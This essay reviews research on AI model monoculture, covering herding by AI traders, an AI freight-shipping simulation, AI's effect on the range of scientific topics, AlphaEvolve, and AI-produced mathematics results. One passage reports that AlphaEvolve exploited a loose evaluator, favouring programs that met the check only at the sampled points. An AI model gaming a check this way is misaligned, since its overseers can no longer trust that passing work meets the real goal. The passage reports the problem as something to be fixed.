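Herding means following other people's trades instead of one's own information. Hansen and Lee tested whether AI models herd by repeating an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Groups of eight traders, all copies of one model, traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. In a second version, the market maker was unsure whether there was any news and adjusted the price more slowly, so following the crowd could be profitable.

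| | People | Average of four AI models |
|---|---|---|
| First version: followed the hint | 46% | 61% |
| First version: made the same trade whatever the hint | 19% | 9% |
| Second version: followed the hint | 51% | 97% |
| Second version: made the same trade whatever the hint | 12% | 0% |

The AI traders never followed the crowd in either version. When they ignored their hints, they traded against the crowd, often because they overlooked what earlier trades revealed. At a price of 15.52, for example, two agents chose to buy even if their hint was bad. One reasoned that a bad hint still left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100. But the price already reflected other traders' sales, and a bad hint lowered the asset's expected value further, to about 7.3.

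Firms that use AI to trade will probably tune it for profit, which could bring herding back. After Hansen and Lee told the models when following the crowd would be profitable, the models followed it in 47% of decisions in the second version. Their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

The experiment gave every trader a separate hint, so it could show whether AI traders copy one another but not whether they start with the same opinion. Hansen and Lee say that model monoculture was not their focus, but one of their variations shows its danger. They used red for good news and green for bad, reversing the usual meaning, and explained this in the instructions. The copies of Claude 3.5, one of Anthropic's models, then all made the wrong trade in every decision, without following one another. The newer Claude 3.7 was not confused by the colors, so better models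 may avoid this particular mistake.

### Rewarding models for being different

Traders have a reason to differ from one another, because a good idea is worth less once everyone uses it. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether AI models can respond to such an incentive. They gave 16 models and 301 people simple tasks such as naming a city or a colour. Some had only to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and others were rewarded for differing from one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer:

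| | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models responded to the incentive but remained more alike than people. Partners who cannot communicate can give different answers only if they think differently or choose at random, and two copies of a program that always gives the same answer to the same question can do neither. Making the models' output more random helped, but people were still better at avoiding each other's answers.

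Some models were much better than others at giving different answers when rewarded for it. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched only 11% of the time, while two copies of Google's Gemma 3 matched 93%. The results suggest that an incentive to differ may not be enough, although naming cities is very different from managing money.

Using different models also helps in prediction markets, where traders bet on future events. Begin (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, reports that mixing models reduced the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40. If this is the correlation between traders' errors, the upper limit on the effective number of traders rises from about 1.5 to 2.5, however many take part. Begin attributes much of the similarity to preference optimization, which trains models on people's ratings. Spiro had suspected this cause but had not tested it.

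### Fifty AI shippers and twenty carriers

The experiments so far involved small groups or single choices. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market for 30 days to see what happens after AI agents all make the same choice. Fifty agents, each acting for a company with goods to ship, chose among 20 trucking companies, or carriers. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and each had a priority, such as low cost or reliability.

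Every day went as follows:

1. Each agent received one load and a list of carriers with their prices, customer ratings and sizes, and ranked its top three.
2. The platform offered the load to the first choice, then to the second and third if the earlier ones were full. If all three were full, nobody carried it.
3. Customers reviewed the carriers that had delivered their loads.
4. Each carrier changed its price according to demand:

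new price = old price × (1 + 0.10 × (tons requested / daily capacity − 1))

A carrier with room for 50 tons that received requests for 150 would raise its price by 20%, up to a fixed maximum.

On the first day, the most popular carrier was the first choice of between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the run, but even the largest carriers had room for only about four average loads. When Ezaki and colleagues kept the carriers the same and changed the model, agents from all three companies had the same favourite, the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability. That was a sensible choice for any one shipper, but the carrier didn't have room for so many at once.

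The consensus soon weakened. In one run, the favourite reached the maximum price within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Shippers whose loads it had turned away tried carriers with few or no reviews. One such carrier had a rating of 0.25 from four early reviews but deserved 0.90. It went on to carry 81 loads and finished at 0.84. The market corrected the rating without anyone investigating it, because shippers had to take their loads somewhere else.

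This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved the shippers' average gain per load. Slower price changes only delayed the favourite's decline. When prices adjusted at a fifth of the normal speed, its share averaged 41% on the second day instead of 23%, but by the end of the month it was about the same as at normal speed. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that the capacity limits spread the loads out and prices determined how fast.

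### Market rules or models?

Ezaki and colleagues argue that the persistence of the initial consensus is "a property of the institutions, not of the model population". Their own results support only part of this. The table shows the share of first choices that went to the three most popular carriers late in the month, with recent days counting most:

| Shippers and rules | Top three carriers' share |
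|---|---|
| OpenAI's model, 20 carriers listed | 46% |
| Same, with each carrier's remaining capacity shown | 29% |
| OpenAI's model, 10 randomly chosen carriers listed | 26–31% |
| All three companies' models mixed, 20 listed | 41% |
| Google's model, 20 listed | 51% |
| Anthropic's model, 20 listed | 25–31% |
| Random choice, 20 listed | 18% |

When agents could see how much room each carrier had left, they avoided the first-day rush, and the shippers' average gain more than doubled. Giving each agent a different, shorter list also spread the loads out, partly because the favourite carrier did not appear on every list. Live ratings worked no better than ratings frozen at the start.

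But replacing OpenAI's model with Anthropic's reduced concentration about as much as showing the remaining capacity did. Ezaki and colleagues also replaced the AI agents with a fixed scoring formula, keeping the same capacity limits and price rule. Carriers then delivered only 23% of loads when all 20 were listed, compared with about 90% with the AI agents. Capacity limits and flexible prices were not enough when participants were nearly identical and adapted too little.

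The evidence that mixing models does little is also weak. The mixed market's share was 41%, below 46% and close to the average of the three models' separate results. With only five runs, Ezaki and colleagues could not rule out a modest benefit. All 50 agents also had the same instructions apart from their priorities. Real companies would write their own instructions and have different contracts, so the first-day rush is probably a worst case.

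The conclusion about capacity limits is also less certain than it sounds, because Ezaki and colleagues inferred the limits' effect by slowing the price changes, not by removing the limits. The simulation does show that market rules can break up a consensus without anyone changing the models, though the models may still matter.

### Mistakes that crowding does not reveal

Freight shippers learn quickly that they have all chosen the same carrier, because it turns their loads away. If all 50 agents instead overlooked that the ten best-rated carriers depend on one bridge, capacity limits would spread the loads over those ten carriers, and the market would look diverse until the bridge closed. The simulation could not test this kind of mistake, because a carrier's reliability did not affect whether it delivered.

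Financial markets can even reward a shared mistake for a while. A shipper who picks a crowded carrier pays more or has to go elsewhere, but an investor who buys a share early profits as others buy it too. People may then trust the model more because of its good results.

If crowding is the hidden danger, as it seems to have been in 2007, showing investors how crowded a position is would help. The Bank of England noted that international regulators were consulting on more public disclosure of the market's combined positions, which would help investors in roughly the way that showing remaining capacity helped shippers. Limits on borrowing would also let more funds survive a fall in prices without selling.

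Neither remedy supplies information that every model lacks. If eight traders have the same wrong hint, slowing their trades or publishing their positions will not reveal that the asset is worthless. Someone with another source of information has to bet against them, with enough money to hold that bet until the others find out. Regulators can run the models through simulated crises to look for shared reactions in advance, but they can only test the kinds of crisis that somebody thinks to simulate.

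## AI tools and the range of scientific research

A market can correct a shared mistake only if somebody holds a different opinion. Science also depends on people trying different things, and AI tools could change how many do. If researchers everywhere use the same tools, they may drift towards the same questions and methods, leaving fewer new variants to select from. But a single AI system can also produce thousands of new variants and test them within hours.

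### Papers that use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. The researchers trained a language model to judge from a paper's title and abstract whether the work had used AI. On papers that experts had also labelled, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, 0.75% of the total. Most of the period predates chatbots, so the results mainly concern older kinds of machine learning.

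Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. AI may not have caused all of this. They classed scientists as AI users if they had published an AI paper, so scientists who published more had more chances to be counted. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, 20% of scientists with 30 papers would count as AI users, compared with 7% of those with 10. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, though they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

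The study measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together. It drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each field, measured the distance from the centre of each group to its farthest paper, and repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in more than 70% of some 200 subfields, and they were concentrated on topics with plentiful data.

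This is good evidence that AI papers cover a narrower range than other papers, but weaker evidence that AI has narrowed science. Papers that rely on any one technique, such as electron microscopy, would probably cover a narrower range than papers in general, because each technique suits some questions better than others. A random thousand papers from the whole period would include only seven or eight that used AI, and the topics of those few would not change the range of the rest. AI narrows science as a whole only if it draws people away from work they would otherwise have done. The career rewards make that plausible, but the comparison does not measure it.

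AlphaFold, an AI tool from Google DeepMind, seems to have had the opposite effect. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which scientists previously had to work out through slow and expensive experiments. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Researchers had neglected these proteins partly for lack of data, and AlphaFold supplied some. Early drug development has not yet shifted similarly. Laboratories also kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, so they can still find out when a prediction is wrong.

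### Many answers, few ideas

Researchers can also ask a chatbot what to study, and chatbots may give them all similar suggestions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, such as requests for a story or a slogan. They had more than 70 language models answer 100 of these requests 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

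These scores sound alarming partly because answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to one request will share a subject and a style. They therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas:

| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
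|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20–32% |
| Same request, all answers from one model | 61% |

The repetition is real but smaller than it first appears. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that most participants had used a chatbot.

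They also found some variety despite the repetition. Of 750 metaphor answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river, but the answers included 37 different comparisons, many of them in answers that listed several. Asking for something unexpected made the most common idea less dominant but did not clearly increase the number of ideas.

A 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser did include a human comparison. About 300 people wrote very short stories, some alone and others with the option of asking GPT-4 for ideas. Readers rated the stories by writers who could get up to five ideas about 8% more novel than those by writers who worked alone, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another. Each writer had good reason to accept the help, even though it made the collection less varied.

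Chemists may rely less on a model's ideas for research proposals than most people do for short stories, because chemists know far more about chemistry than most people know about writing fiction.

### When slower sharing helps

Less variety can stop a scientific community from correcting an error, according to simulations that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007. The simulated scientists faced a bandit problem, a repeated choice between two methods whose success rates they could learn only from results. Scientists who saw only some of their colleagues' results took longer to agree than those who saw all of them, but more often agreed on the better method.

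Suppose an established method is known to work 50% of the time, and a new one actually works 55% of the time. Five scientists each try the new method 20 times, and each gives it up if it worked in less than 50% of the trials they have seen.

| | All share at once | No sharing in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five give up the better method | 13% | 0.1% |
| Average share of scientists who give it up | 13% | 25% |

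If scientists share their results at once, an unlucky start can end the whole line of work. Somebody will almost certainly continue it if they wait, and will have many more results to share later, but more scientists will use the worse method in the meantime.

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, repeated Zollman's simulations with other numbers and found that limited sharing helps only small communities working on hard problems. In the example, too, full sharing would mislead everyone less than once in 100,000 times if the new method worked 70% of the time, or if twenty scientists each ran 100 trials. Limiting communication would then only slow the scientists down. Since people rarely know in advance how hard a problem is, Rosenstock and colleagues call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation".

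They are probably right about the recommendation, but the danger Zollman identified can still arise where few laboratories work on a question and the differences are small. Zollman's later simulations suggest that stubborn scientists, who need a lot of evidence to change their minds, can also reduce this danger by continuing a line of work even when everyone shares all their results. A funder could achieve much the same by paying one group to continue with an unpopular method for a few years, without asking anyone to withhold results.

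AI tools could make researchers' judgements less independent or more so. If every researcher asks the same model for a summary of the literature, they may all get the same discouraging account of one early failure. But Hao and colleagues found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They regard this as a loss, since groups that don't read one another may duplicate work. By Zollman's reasoning, reading one another less could also keep the groups' judgements more independent.

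### Variants from a single operator

Variation need not come from separate people at all. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write computer programs and then selects among them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe how it works:

1. A user supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that gives each program a score.
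2. A language model makes altered copies of some of the better programs.
3. The evaluator runs each copy and scores the result.
4. The higher-scoring copies become the starting point for the next round.

In a test on 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. In the mode used most, each program it generated was itself a search method. A program might get 100 seconds to find, say, the best way of packing shapes into a box, and could try millions of arrangements in that time.

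The language model's changes are informed guesses rather than random ones, but much of the improvement still comes from selecting among them. Variation also helped when a single operator supplied all of it. Runs that used only the most capable language models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheaper models generally produced worse ideas but made the attempts more varied.

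*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve can also keep programs in separate groups, called islands, to stop the whole population from becoming alike. In such systems, the islands usually exchange programs only occasionally. An operator can therefore limit sharing, which helps with hard problems in Zollman's model, and change the limit if it turns out to be a mistake.

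The evaluator is the weak point. Suppose a curve has to stay above zero everywhere, but the evaluator checks it at only 100 points. Selection will then favour any program that finds a curve dipping below zero between those points. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve exploiting loopholes like this and had to write stricter evaluators. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out what it should reward.

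### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against the worry that reliance on a few AI models will hold back discovery. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. On 20 November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's internal Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

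*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 372 results from a single unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. The model failed on more than 90% of them, but the failures did no harm beyond using up computing time. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture by showing one case where it fails. Most of the rest were general proofs, so the model could do more than search for odd cases.

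Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of these math results came from one AI agent given one prompt. Evolution among competing programs therefore contributed little to them, but they show that a central system can make discoveries that thousands of independent mathematicians had missed.

Checking made it practical to use so many results. For 42% of them, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. OpenAI also withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long. No person could read all of it carefully, but a computer can confirm that it has no gaps.

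A theorem can be certain before most mathematicians understand it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects people would find many new uses for the ideas in OpenAI's papers once they understood them. This is a reason to keep studying proofs that nobody doubts.

The count is limited evidence about variety because it covers problems that people had already posed and ranks them by how often papers mention them. If AI drew mathematicians away from inventing unusual questions, the number of famous problems solved could keep rising for years before anyone noticed the change. Hard problems also remain. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI models $300 of computing for each conjecture. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five models, solved 3% of them.

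### Why cheap and reliable checks matter

With a good check, an operator can make up for a model's repetitiveness by generating more ideas. If a model produces a useful idea in only 1% of its attempts, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing it at least once, and the operator can use the check to identify it. More attempts do not help if the model never produces the idea.

The check has to be reliable because good ideas are rare. Suppose a system generates 10,000 candidates and ten of them are real improvements. A check that passes all ten, but also passes 1% of the bad candidates, accepts about 100 bad ones, so only one accepted candidate in eleven is a real improvement. A second check with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes would cut the 100 to about one, but if both checks are language models, they might make many of the same mistakes.

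The cost of testing matters just as much. At one cent per check, testing all 10,000 candidates costs $100. If each test is a $1,000 laboratory experiment, testing them all costs $10 million, so somebody has to choose a few in advance. That choice depends on judgement, and if every laboratory uses the same model to make it, they may all discard the same good candidate and never find out.

In many sciences, ideas are slow or impossible to test. A drug trial can take years, and historians cannot rerun the past. Protein research falls between these fields and mathematics, because experiments can test AlphaFold's predictions, but only slowly. AI's success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in medicine if most research teams got their ideas from the same two or three models. AI might help medicine by making experiments cheaper, so that more ideas could be tested.

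### How to tell whether errors go uncorrected

A narrower range of topics could help scientists find errors. Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work may make replication easier. Ten groups studying one disease will probably catch a mistake sooner than a single group would, unless all ten use the same flawed dataset or model.

Researchers would have to measure how long false findings survive to learn whether narrowing leaves errors in place. They could draw random samples of published findings from fields that adopted AI early and from similar fields that adopted it late, then repeat the work with new data and different methods. Counting published corrections would not be enough, because it misses errors nobody has noticed. If more false findings remained uncorrected in the early adopters, and the difference appeared only after they adopted AI, that would be evidence of harm to error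 correction. The evidence would be stronger if the surviving errors came from data or models that most of the field shared. If the two groups did equally well, the narrowing would have reduced variety without making errors last longer.

A funder could test the value of the missing work more directly by choosing at random among sound proposals on neglected topics, spending the same amount on popular ones, and counting how often each set of projects overturned an accepted result. If the projects on neglected topics did so more often, researchers' shared preferences would have been leaving mistakes uncorrected. To attribute this to AI, the funder would also need to show that researchers had avoided those topics because of AI tools.
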